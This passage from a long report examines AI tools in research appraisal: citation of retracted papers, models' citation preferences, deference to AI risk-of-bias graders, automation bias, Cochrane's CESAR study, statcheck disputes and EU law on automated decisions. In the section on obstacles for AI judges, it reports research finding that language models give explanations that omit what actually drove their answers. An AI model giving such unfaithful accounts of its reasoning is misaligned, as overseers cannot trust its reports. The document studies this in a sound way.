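Much of this comes from faults in the data that tools receive, which developers can fix quickly. Consensus added retraction records from several sources, and in a repeat test in August 2025 it cited five of the 21 papers, down from 18. Elicit removes papers that the research catalogue OpenAlex marks as retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* found that OpenAlex had marked 392 of 397 retracted papers. All of them had been retracted for at least two years, however, and newer retractions may take time to appear. Tay points out in *How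 should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* that a tool will also miss a retraction if a user uploads an old PDF and the tool does not check its status.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for measuring the problem:

retraction score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

A report with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, scores 0.95 because the formula counts every citation equally. If the retracted paper is Larkfield, the answer to the doctor's question still depends on it despite the high score, and the other 19 citations may concern how the drug works or who has high blood pressure.

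### Which papers do models prefer?

When models suggest references from memory, they mostly suggest highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the real papers cited by ten models had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in the same fields. Human authors also cite famous papers more than typical ones, so this comparison doesn't show that models favor famous papers more than people do. Between 77% and 92% of the papers the models cited were open access.

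*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison. The researchers removed nearly 64,000 citing sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, to write replacements with real references. The papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose for the same kind of sentence. This gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers dropped the 18% to 60% of the models' suggestions that they could not match to a database, and models probably reproduce the details of famous papers most accurately.

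The models also toned down criticism. Human authors cited work to disagree with it or improve on it in 19% of sentences, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. Where the human sentence was critical, the models wrote a supportive one between 12% and 31% of the time. So even if a failed replication of Larkfield is published, a model's draft could still cite Larkfield as established.

The evidence on whether models favour older or newer papers is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that models chose older papers than human authors did, but the test used articles published after the models' training ended, so the human authors could cite work the models had never seen. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models favoured recent papers, highly cited papers and prestigious journals. In practice, AI use does not seem to make reference lists older. *AI and the research assistant*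 (2026) found that 512 economics working papers whose authors disclosed using AI cited literature 1.24 years newer than other papers did. Excluding papers about AI shrank the gap to 0.54 years, which could be chance.

AI models favour some papers over others even when signs of prestige are hidden. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models random sets of 30 papers from a pool of 120 on one machine-learning topic. They kept the real titles and abstracts, but used false authors and years and hid journals and citation counts. Each model could cite at most ten papers per set. The twelve papers each model cited most received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of its citations, compared with 15.6% if it had chosen at random. Claude Opus 4.8 never cited 11 of the papers, although it saw each of them about 30 times.

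Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic largely preferred the same papers, so asking several of them gives less variety than it appears to. Even with the best mixture of models, 55% of the excess concentration remained. The test detected no shared preference among eight human experts, who completed 53 of the same tasks.

It is less clear that the models chose badly. One expert did 41 of the 53 tasks, so the comparison with humans rests mostly on one person's judgment. The study did not measure the quality of the papers, and the models may have agreed because some abstracts were more useful. The experiment does show that many different models can pass over a paper because of how its title and abstract read.

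The concentration also depended on the limit of ten citations. In trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were no more concentrated than random ones. A short answer to a doctor, with three or four references, is therefore likely to favour the models' preferred papers much more than a long report does.

Developers can also build prestige into a tool deliberately. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) describes a browser extension that ranks new papers partly by their authors' records, to find those likely to attract early citations. In one test, the researchers used a version of the score that also counted institutions to select papers for an AI research planner. Links to an author's record, an institution or a network of related authors accompanied 79.2% of the planner's citations, compared with 56.4% when papers were selected only by matching words. If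 many researchers relied on such a ranking, it could help cause the citations it predicts.

### More reading or less?

People reweighted findings long before AI tools did. Well-known work tends to attract still more credit, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. Liu and colleagues mapped who had written papers with whom and found that human authors often cited people close to them in that network, especially to support a claim, while the models cited more distant authors. People also don't reliably avoid citing retracted work. In the study of training data, 53% of a sample of retracted papers had a citation from a work published at least a year after the retraction.

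A conventional search engine also ranks some papers lower, but it leaves the reader to open and compare them. It may also show a warning more reliably. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* reports that PubMed and the publisher's site had both clearly marked a breast cancer study as retracted. Systematic reviewers go further and record their search, their reasons for excluding studies and the weight each trial received.

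The argument that AI tools widen reading rests mostly on what their searches find. Asta's 113,000 queries produced about four million citations to roughly two million different publications, far more than any group of experts could know. The system in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* found eligible studies that Cochrane teams had probably missed. *Who Gets Cited?* reports that biases by gender, ethnicity and country were weaker in models' reference lists than in human ones.

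The argument that AI tools narrow the range of research people see rests on what happens after the search, when a model cuts hundreds of passages down to a few references and one conclusion. The same answer can both widen and narrow that range. A review team that exports all the papers a tool found may discover a small trial from a hospital it had never heard of. A doctor who reads only the final paragraph will probably see the papers that most models prefer, and may not learn that the trial exists.

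## When should people defer to an AI verdict, and can they still check it?

People can reasonably defer to an AI system that has been right more often than they have on the same kind of question, as long as they know of nothing important that it missed. Programs that check arithmetic can meet that standard, but systems that grade evidence mostly do not yet, because their scores measure agreement with human raters, whose own accuracy is unknown. Human oversight can partly make up for this, but only if reviewers form an opinion before they see the system's verdict and have enough time and skill to judge the paper themselves.

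### Relying on people who know more

A doctor who prescribes pelorine has probably not read the Larkfield trial. The doctor relies on a guideline panel, which relies on a review team, which relies on the researchers. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that this reliance is rational. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for a claim, B has good reasons to believe the claim, even if B doesn't know A's reasons or couldn't understand them. Hardwig, for example, believes that relativity physics is correct but can't read the mathematics behind it.

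The alternative to deferring to experts is to think for oneself about everything, which Hardwig calls a romantic ideal. Anyone who tried would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because nobody has the time or training to gather all the evidence. Checking an expert's reputation usually means asking other experts, so it doesn't avoid deference either. Hardwig thinks science itself depends on this kind of reliance on others.

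A chain of this kind has to end with someone who has the evidence. If the review team accepts an AI system's rating of Larkfield without reading the paper, only the AI system in the doctor's chain has examined the trial's methods. The review team also has less excuse for deferring than the doctor, because a trained reviewer can read the paper and rate it in about half an hour. Hardwig's argument applies only weakly to the team, since it is about people who cannot assess the evidence.

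### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons on a question, a view known as preemptionism. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main argument for it, which is that if an authority is reliably right more often than you are, mixing your own opinion with its judgement tends to make you less accurate.

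Suppose a reviewer and an AI system each sort 1,000 trials into sound and unsound. The AI is right about 900 and the reviewer about 750, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 300 trials, and the AI will be right about 225 of those. The reviewer's final accuracy depends on what happens when they disagree:

| What the reviewer does in a disagreement | Correct ratings out of 1,000 |
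|---|---|
| Always keeps their own rating | 750 |
| Tosses a coin | 825 |
| Always accepts the AI's rating | 900 |
| Overrules the AI on 60 trials and is right about 45 of them | 930 |
| Overrules the AI on 60 trials and is right about 15 of them | 870 |

Zagzebski's policy of deferring works better than any general habit of compromising between the AI's verdict and one's own. A reviewer can do better only by recognizing when the AI is wrong, so the case for overruling it depends on whether reviewers have that ability.

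Jennifer Lackey objects that preemptionism can trap people in a corrupt community, because someone who has set aside their own reasons may struggle to notice that the authority has gone wrong. A defender can reply that people may still doubt the source, for instance if other authorities disagree with it or it contradicts itself. Lange thinks AI systems are harder to doubt because they don't show hesitation or self-doubt. That is somewhat overstated for AI graders, since a user can expose doubtful ratings by having the same paper graded several times.

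Lange's own proposal treats the AI's output as one strong reason among others. The user should withhold deference in four situations, which might arise for Larkfield as follows:

- **The question is outside the system's tested domain.** Its developers tested it on drug trials, and the reviewer wants to use it on an observational study of pelorine.
- **There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.** The system has repeatedly marked down trials only because their reports were brief.
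- **A comparably reliable authority disagrees.** An experienced Cochrane team has rated the same result at low risk of bias.
- **The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.** The reviewer has read the trial's protocol, which explains how staff were kept from knowing who received the drug.

In every other case, Lange's user defers, and so will often act exactly as Zagzebski's would. But Lange's user has to keep looking for exceptions, which takes time and expertise. Lange concludes that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities, though some medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come close.

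### Can a program be an authority?

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be an authority. As Lange presents Rico Hauswald's view, an authority is a source in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, so an AI system can be one without having beliefs. Other accounts require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects the idea that high accuracy gives an AI system genuine expertise, and with it the suggestion that people have a duty to rely on accurate systems.

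Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that the usual philosophical account of trust does not explain how scientists can properly depend on an opaque AI system. Scientists who cannot check each other's work need to trust one another, and on this account, trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable, which an opaque AI system cannot be.

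A review team doesn't need to settle the definition. People rely on thermometers without thinking of them as experts, because they can test a thermometer against known temperatures. But RoB 2 asks for judgements, such as whether patients dropped out for reasons that distort the result. A team that delegates those judgements needs to know how often the system gets them right and who is responsible for its mistakes.

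### Testing an AI grader

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the two broad approaches are to assess the issue yourself or to assess how reliable the experts are. Goldman takes the second, because a layperson lacks the training for the first. The relevant evidence includes the experts' arguments, their credentials, their interests, whether other experts agree and how often they have been right before.

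Track record is the most useful of these for judging an AI system, since a user can count its successes without understanding how it works. Systems that forecast replication or look for planted errors have such a record, but AI graders, including GPT-5, have only a record of agreeing with human raters.

A good record on one task may mean little on another. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, imagine someone who asks a chatbot about an irregular mole and believes its reassuring answer because its last ten pieces of advice were good. They cite a 2025 study in which two versions of ChatGPT could not reliably identify melanoma. Similarly, a model that summarises trials well may still rate them badly. Reviewers often lack basic information about performance. In a 2022 survey of 253 people who work on reviews, health technology assessments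 and guidelines, described by Tahmasebi and colleagues, 89% had used an automation tool, but many had abandoned one, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well the tools performed.

Agreement between several AI systems is weaker evidence than it looks if they learned from the same material. Goldman similarly argues that a human expert who simply repeats another's opinion adds no weight to it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this is not always true. If a colleague usually follows you but would have objected to an obvious mistake, their agreement gives you some evidence. But a model that repeats a published rating it has memorised adds no evidence for that rating. Evaluations of AI tools also need to be independent. Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane launches adaptive platform study to evaluate AI tools for evidence synthesis* reports Cochrane's concern that many existing evaluations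 rely on studies by the tools' own developers.

Philosophers disagree about how much an AI system's reasons matter. Lange cites Durán and Jongsma, who argue that trust in a medical AI system depends on its reliability and does not necessarily require transparency. That is plausible for a system with a long record of correct answers. An AI grader has no such record, so a reviewer has to examine the support it gives for each rating. Its explanation may not describe how it reached the rating, but the reviewer can look up a quotation from the paper and decide whether it supports the rating. Checking quotations does not show what the system missed. If it quotes Larkfield's description of randomisation accurately but misses a paragraph about patients who dropped out, the reviewer will find the omission only by reading the paper.

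An AI system also cannot answer for its mistakes, so a person or organisation has to. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who use technology to hand intellectual work to AI remain just as responsible for mistakes in the final product. The group that designed the technology may sometimes share that responsibility. Holding someone responsible for the rating of Larkfield can make it more accurate only if that person can check it.

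### What the joint statement and RAISE require

Organisations that produce systematic reviews have mostly tried to solve these problems by requiring human oversight. In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint statement in their four journals, *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). It allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of their review.

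Authors should declare any AI system that "makes or suggests judgements", including judgements about risk of bias and GRADE ratings. They generally do not have to declare help with spelling or grammar. The declaration should give the tool's name and version, the date of use, evidence that it works for this purpose, its limitations and any interests the authors have in it. Where practical, authors should also publish their prompts and the tool's outputs. A critic of the Larkfield rating could then see what the AI system had suggested and whether the reviewers had changed it.

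The statement requires human oversight of AI but doesn't specify what a reviewer must do to provide it. It sets no minimum time for reading a paper, and it doesn't require the reviewer to rate the paper before seeing the AI's rating.

The RAISE guidance, which the four organisations support, is more specific. It has five categories of use, which Cochrane reproduces:

| Category | What reviewers may do with the output |
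|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use it directly, after accounting for limitations and possible biases |
| Human verification required | Use it after a person has checked it carefully, typically by reading all of it |
| Requires validation within the review | Use it if the tool performs well enough in a test on this review |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Treat it as a starting point to refine extensively, or as an addition to the usual methods |
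| Not acceptable for use | Do not rely on it |

Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* lists quality assessment, screening and data extraction as examples of tasks that require validation. To validate a tool, the team tests it on part of the review and, if it does well enough, may use its other outputs without reading each one. Validation is a less demanding safeguard for risk-of-bias ratings than verification, in which someone checks the outputs themselves, because most of the ratings may never be checked individually.

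A test within one review may also be too small to measure the AI's agreement with reviewers precisely. Suppose the reviewers rate ten trials themselves and the AI matches nine of their ratings. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate of agreement runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. RAISE gives performance comparable to a human's as an example of an adequate standard, but that standard is low for RoB 2, because experienced raters often disagree when they use it. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that reviewers have not agreed on how good a tool needs to be.

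*Efficiency must not compromise trustworthiness in rating certainty and formulating recommendations* (Wu, Guyatt and Yao, The BMJ, 2025) argues that AI-assisted GRADE ratings should build on the principles of Core GRADE, a streamlined version of the method. Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's creators, is working on an AI tool to produce such ratings. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists choices that a person still has to make or check, such as the exact question, the statistical model and the smallest effect that would matter to patients.

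The choice of the smallest reduction that matters can decide the grade. The pooled reduction for pelorine is 7 mmHg, with an interval from 3.8 to 10.2. If the smallest reduction that matters is 3 mmHg, the whole interval is above it and the evidence is precise enough. If it is 5 mmHg, the true effect might be too small to matter, and the team may have to lower the certainty by one level. An AI system can instantly compare the interval with either threshold, but someone has to choose between 3 and 5 on behalf of patients. Guyatt wants AI to justify all its key decisions so that a person can check them, and expects that person to need a deep understanding of GRADE.

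### People and models rating together

An AI system can be less accurate than a person and still be useful as a second rater. In *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, Woelfle, Ioannidis and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 112 systematic reviews and 56 randomised trials. They scored the models and individual human raters against human consensus. They also paired a person with a model, accepted the ratings on which the two agreed, and deferred the rest to another rater.

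| Task | One person | One model | Person and model, when they agreed | Ratings deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fully a review reports its methods (PRISMA) | 89% | 63% to 70% | 89% to 96% | 25% to 35% |
| How rigorous a review's methods are (AMSTAR) | 89% | 53% to 74% | 91% to 95% | 27% to 30% |
| How closely a trial resembles ordinary care (PRECIS-2) | 75% | 38% to 55% | 80% to 86% | 71% to 76% |

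Every model did worse than a person working alone. But the ratings on which a model and a person agreed were usually more accurate than the person's ratings overall, and the team could use the disagreements to decide which ratings to recheck. For the two tools that assess reviews, a second human rater would have had to settle at most about a third of the ratings. For PRECIS-2, more than two thirds would still have needed another rater, so the model saved little work.

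In the best PRISMA result, the person and the model agreed on 65 of every 100 ratings. Two or three of those 65 were wrong, and nobody would have rechecked them. The test used models from 2024 or earlier and did not cover RoB 2 or GRADE, so the figures for a current model rating Larkfield could be quite different.

The method works only if the two raters judge separately. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite good reason to reject it, can undermine that. In the earlier example of 1,000 trials, the reviewer and the AI disagreed about 300, and both were wrong about another 25. If a third rater settles every disagreement, only those 25 mistakes go unnoticed. But if the reviewer sees the AI's rating first and adopts it in 40% of the cases where they would have disagreed, the team sees only 180 disagreements, and unnoticed mistakes rise from 25 to 55. Because the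 raters agree more often, the process looks more reliable even though it misses more mistakes.

Most tests of AI graders compare ratings that people and models made separately, so they can't show how often a reviewer would defer to the AI. But reviewers have an incentive to defer. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as probably cancerous. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary treatment, but a doctor who overrides it has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and may be blamed if the AI turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon concludes that a clinician's oversight can't be relied on as a failsafe and that it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. A reviewer faces a milder version of the same problem if accepting the AI's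 rating takes one click and changing it requires a written explanation.

AI can still catch human mistakes, and its advantage is clearest when the alternative is a single overworked person. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a person who screens abstracts alone wrongly excludes 13% of relevant studies, and suggest that an AI system could be the second screener.

### Cochrane's platform study

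Cochrane is now testing how people and AI tools work together on real reviews. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for the study, known as CESAR. The study's design is based on adaptive platform trials, which tested several COVID-19 treatments against a shared control group and dropped the ones that failed. In CESAR, the treatments are AI tools and the control is the usual process, in which two trained people do each task independently.

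*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* compares people working alone, people working with an AI tool, and the AI tool alone. It is due to cover about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Cochrane received 48 submissions from developers and chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with five more in reserve. Gartlehner, who works at RTI International, discloses in the paper that RTI invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024, and reports no personal interest in either tool.

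Researchers can remove a tool partway through if it doesn't meet set limits. A screening tool fails if it finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that share is below 95%. A tool that found 180 of 200 relevant studies would fail because its interval ends at about 94%. A tool that found 18 of 20 would continue because, with so little data, its true rate could still be above 95%. A data extraction tool fails if more than 3% of the items it extracts contain major errors (ones that could lead to wrong conclusions).

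The screening limits come from a survey of what users expect from AI tools, so they reflect what reviewers would accept, which may not be what patients need. The study will also trace how errors affect meta-analyses and certainty ratings. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner describes it as the first study to try to measure this. Missing a trial of 20 patients may change nothing, but missing Larkfield would reverse the conclusion about pelorine.

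CESAR covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction, but not risk of bias or GRADE, because Cochrane chose the tasks where AI tools looked most promising. Good results would therefore not justify relying on AI for those two tasks. The study could still provide evidence about human oversight. If people working with a tool leave nearly as many errors as the tool does alone, their checking achieves little. In September 2026 Cochrane (2026) expected findings later that year, but it had apparently published none by early December.

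### What makes a check real

The simplest protection against automation bias is to have the reviewer rate the paper first. Review software could hide the AI's rating until the reviewer has entered their own, then keep a record of both. The record would help show whether reviewers were still judging independently. If their disagreements with the AI fell from 30% of trials to 5% with no change in the model or the kind of trial, reviewers might have started guessing the AI's rating or looking at it before entering their own.

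Reviewers also need enough time to read the paper. At 28 minutes per trial, the average in one test of RoB 2, two people would need about 93 hours to rate 100 trials. If an AI system replaced the second rater, and another person rated only the 30% of trials on which the AI and the first rater disagreed, the work would take about 61 hours. A manager could cut it to about eight hours by giving one person five minutes to approve each AI rating. But nobody can read a trial report properly in five minutes, so the reviewer would mostly be checking whether the AI's explanation sounded sensible.

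Skill is harder to protect because it can fade without anyone noticing. Lange worries that experts who routinely defer will lose the ability to challenge the AI, and argues that treating its output as one reason among others will keep them involved. That may be too optimistic, since experts who follow Lange's rule would still defer in most cases. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) warn that researchers who use AI for complex work may believe they understand more than they do, a problem they call "illusions of understanding". For example, a reviewer who has approved 500 AI ratings may feel experienced without ever having had to decide alone whether missing patients mattered.

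Review teams could have people rate some trials without AI, especially while new reviewers are training. They could also tell reviewers that a few of the AI ratings they see will be deliberately wrong, then count how many they catch. Both measures take some of the time that AI saves. But developers also need skilled human raters, because they test new systems against human ratings. If those raters have learned to copy an older model, a new model's score will mostly measure how well it agrees with the old one.

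## How can an author contest an automated verdict?

An author can contest an automated verdict most easily when anyone can repeat the check and see which step went wrong. This is possible with recalculated statistics, only partly possible with a language model's critique, and hardly possible with a classifier's score. The law offers little help, because data-protection rules cover decisions about people, which excludes most verdicts on papers.

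### 50,000 reports on PubPeer

In August 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, ran statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values, on more than 50,000 psychology papers. Hartgerink posted a report on each paper to PubPeer, which emailed the authors. Even papers without errors got a report, according to Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries*. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop was irritated to receive an alert about a comment that had found nothing wrong. Bishop told Motherboard that the project left scientists to check the results and answer them in public.

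The program statcheck flagged two papers by Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist at the University of Kaiserslautern. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) reviews the reports. The first listed 18 potentially incorrect results, of which four were real mistakes. In the second, one of 17 was real. Most of the false alarms occurred because Schmidt had adjusted the p-values to account for data that violated an assumption of the test, but had printed the original degrees of freedom beside them, as is customary. For one test the paper gave p = 0.053, but statcheck calculated 0.038, the value it would have accepted from an author who had wrongly skipped the adjustment.

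The report warned that its results were not definitive and needed manual inspection. But PubPeer was best known for exposing faked data, so authors could not tell whether the report was a friendly reminder or an accusation of misconduct. Mathias Kauff, another psychologist whose work was flagged, felt "a bit frightened and exposed" over what Kauff said were rounding errors, according to Pesquisa FAPESP.

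In October the German Psychological Society's *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016) objected that Hartgerink had screened papers without the authors' knowledge and published the results before they could check or answer them. The society wanted authors to see a report before it was published, false positives to be taken down at once, and researchers to stop using statcheck until its error rates were clear.

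Statcheck's developers and Hartgerink replied in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016). They pointed out that they had already compared the program with manual checks, and they defended discussing errors publicly because their private letters to authors had never led to a documented correction. In a separate reply, Hartgerink (2016) added that authors were in the best position to verify a report and could comment beneath it. One team had done so, found two reporting mistakes of its own, and called the report a "great service". Hartgerink was also rescanning the papers with a newer version of statcheck, because the old one had misread a type of t-test in 151 of 50,845 papers.

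The developers had a good case for checking papers without permission, but the society was right about the procedure, because authors could add a comment but could not get a false report removed. In May 2017 Schmidt found that even demonstrably wrong reports had still not been corrected. Schmidt later reanalysed a validation study by the developers and found that only 29 of 48 flags (60%) were correct.

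The lasting change was to run statcheck before publication. The publisher PsychOpen (2017) began running it on every accepted research article and asking authors to fix any inconsistencies. LSE's *statcheck: a spellchecker for statistics* (2018) reported that two leading psychology journals had made it a standard part of peer review. Checking before publication lets an author explain an adjusted p-value to an editor in private, and a false alarm leaves no public trace.

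Checking papers before publication also seems to reduce errors. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compared two journals that had adopted the program with two similar journals that had not, using more than 7,000 articles. The rate of inconsistent p-values fell considerably faster at the journals with statcheck, though they chose to adopt it and may have become stricter in other ways. Checking before publication doesn't help with papers already in print, and YesNoError later published many AI flags that nobody had checked.

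### What an appeal requires

An author who wants to overturn a verdict needs six things, several of which were missing in 2016.

1. **Notice.** The authors have to learn of the verdict, preferably before readers do. PubPeer's emails seemed to fail when an author had moved to another university.
2. **Reasons specific to the paper.** The authors of the invented Larkfield trial cannot answer "serious risk of bias". They can answer "the paper does not report whether staff knew which patients received pelorine".
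3. **Access to the method.** This means the program and its version, any instructions someone gave it, and the text it read, since a model that saw only the abstract may have missed the relevant paragraph.
4. **A reviewer who can reverse the verdict.** This person should be independent of whoever issued it. In an earlier version of the reply, Schmidt recounts submitting it to the journal that had published the statcheck study. The journal rejected it, and one of the reviewers, who signed the review, was statcheck's co-developer Michèle Nuijten. Journals often consult the target of a criticism, but that person should not have the deciding voice.
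5. **A time limit.** A correction that arrives after the guideline panel has met may be useless to the author.
6. **Correction wherever the verdict has spread.** If a review team withdraws its "high risk" rating of Larkfield, the old rating may live on in other reviews, a guideline and the answers of AI assistants.

How hard these are to provide depends on the kind of verdict:

| | Recalculated p-value | Language model's critique | Classifier's score |
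|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Easy to send | Often none, if a review team uses the critique internally | Journals may keep the score secret so that paper mills cannot adapt |
| Specific reasons | The printed and recalculated numbers | Usually detailed, sometimes wrong about the paper | None |
| Access to the method | Free, open code | Requires the prompt and the exact model | Rerunning the code gives the same score without explaining it |
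| Who can settle it | Anyone who knows the test | Someone who reads the paper and knows the field | Someone who investigates the data |
| Likely time | Minutes | Hours | Weeks or months |
| Correction | Amend one report | Find the reviews and summaries that used it | Find every journal that received the score |

Suppose statcheck flags Larkfield's sleep result. The authors can point to their protocol, which specified a one-sided test, and an editor can then close the case.

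Suppose a language model makes two criticisms of the trial: the authors did not conceal the order of treatments, and too many patients dropped out. The authors can refute the first by pointing to a paragraph the model overlooked. That won't work for the second, because the number of dropouts is undisputed and the disagreement is about whether it matters.

If a classifier gives a clinical trial paper a 0.83 probability of coming from a paper mill, the authors have no specific claim to refute. They can only try to prove that they ran the trial by sending patient records and ethics approvals, which they may no longer have.

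### Verdicts that anyone can rerun

Repeating a check is useful only if people also agree on what each step means. Anyone with a copy of a paper-mill classifier could run it on Larkfield and get 0.83 again, but still not know whether the score was right. With statcheck, Schmidt could identify the exact numbers that had caused the program's error, and any statistician could confirm the explanation without trusting either side.

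Mathematics now has the most extreme example of a verdict that anyone can rerun. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and several independent checks had confirmed it by the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), reports further computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a later 76,000-line version.

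No referee could have read the proof's 17 million lines, but a sceptic can verify them by running the checker on another computer, without having to trust Claude or Anthropic. People still have to confirm that the formal statement at the end expresses the Riemann hypothesis, though that statement is far shorter than the proof.

Judgements about bias or indirectness cannot be certified in this way, because no agreed rules determine the right rating from a trial's text. A program could certify that a reviewer applied RoB 2's algorithm correctly to a set of answers, but not that "probably no" was the right answer to whether Larkfield's staff knew who was taking pelorine. Indirectness is even harder to certify, because it depends on facts about patients that the paper does not contain and on how much difference a guideline panel will tolerate.

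An appeal against this kind of opinion can still correct factual mistakes, or show that the same system did not mark down another trial for the same flaw. If the two sides still disagree, a second opinion may only produce another defensible rating. In that case, publishing the authors' reply next to the rating would be more honest than declaring one side right.

### Obstacles peculiar to AI judges

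Language models often change their ratings when rerun, so an author or a critic can keep trying until they get the rating they want. Suppose a model rates Larkfield "high risk" in 60% of runs. If the authors may run it three times and submit the best result, they have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of getting at least one milder rating. A critic with three attempts has a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of getting at least one "high". An appeal body would have to fix the number of runs in advance and publish all of them. A 60 to 40 split is a good reason to have a person decide.

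Developers also withdraw their models. Anthropic retired Claude 2 in July 2025, the same year Eisele-Metzger and colleagues published their test of how well it graded trials. An author who appealed against a Claude 2 rating today could not rerun it. A newer model would have different strengths and weaknesses, so its answer would be a new verdict on the paper. Old versions of statcheck remain usable because its code is open. Review teams could get the same benefit by using models they can download and archive, though these may be less accurate than the best commercial ones. At a minimum, they should keep the full prompt, the text given to the model and every output.

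The hardest obstacle is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and explained their choices without mentioning the pattern. These were early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but if a model that judges papers behaves the same way, Larkfield's authors might disprove every reason in its critique and get the same rating back with new reasons.

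People do this too, but with a model the authors can run an experiment. They can add a sentence to a copy of the paper saying that staff did not know who received pelorine, then submit both versions several times. If the rating improves, the missing information mattered. If it never changes, the model's criticism about staff probably had little to do with the rating.

### What the law offers

The nearest thing to a legal right of appeal is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016), which gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions for it to apply: the decision must be about an individual, rest solely on automated processing, and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person.

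Most verdicts on papers fail at least one of these conditions. A low rating for Larkfield is a judgement about a trial, and its authors may notice no effect beyond fewer citations. If an editor investigates a flag, the decision is not solely automated.

Article 22 can still apply when a person makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores and passed them to lenders, who decided whom to lend to. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a company that sells paper-mill scores might be making automated decisions about authors if journals reject nearly every paper with a high score. An author would also have to show that the score was personal data. That may not be difficult, since the court held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments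 on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. But rejecting a manuscript may not affect its author significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, and courts do not seem to have applied it to a scientific paper.

Article 22 also has exceptions, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* as express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. A publisher might therefore try to obtain consent through its submission form, but it would still have to provide safeguards such as human intervention.

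A second ruling, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is useful even where the law does not apply. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation clear enough to understand and challenge the decision, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, much like the experiment with the extra sentence in the Larkfield paper. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Journals could use an independent expert in the same way when they don't want paper mills to learn how a classifier works.

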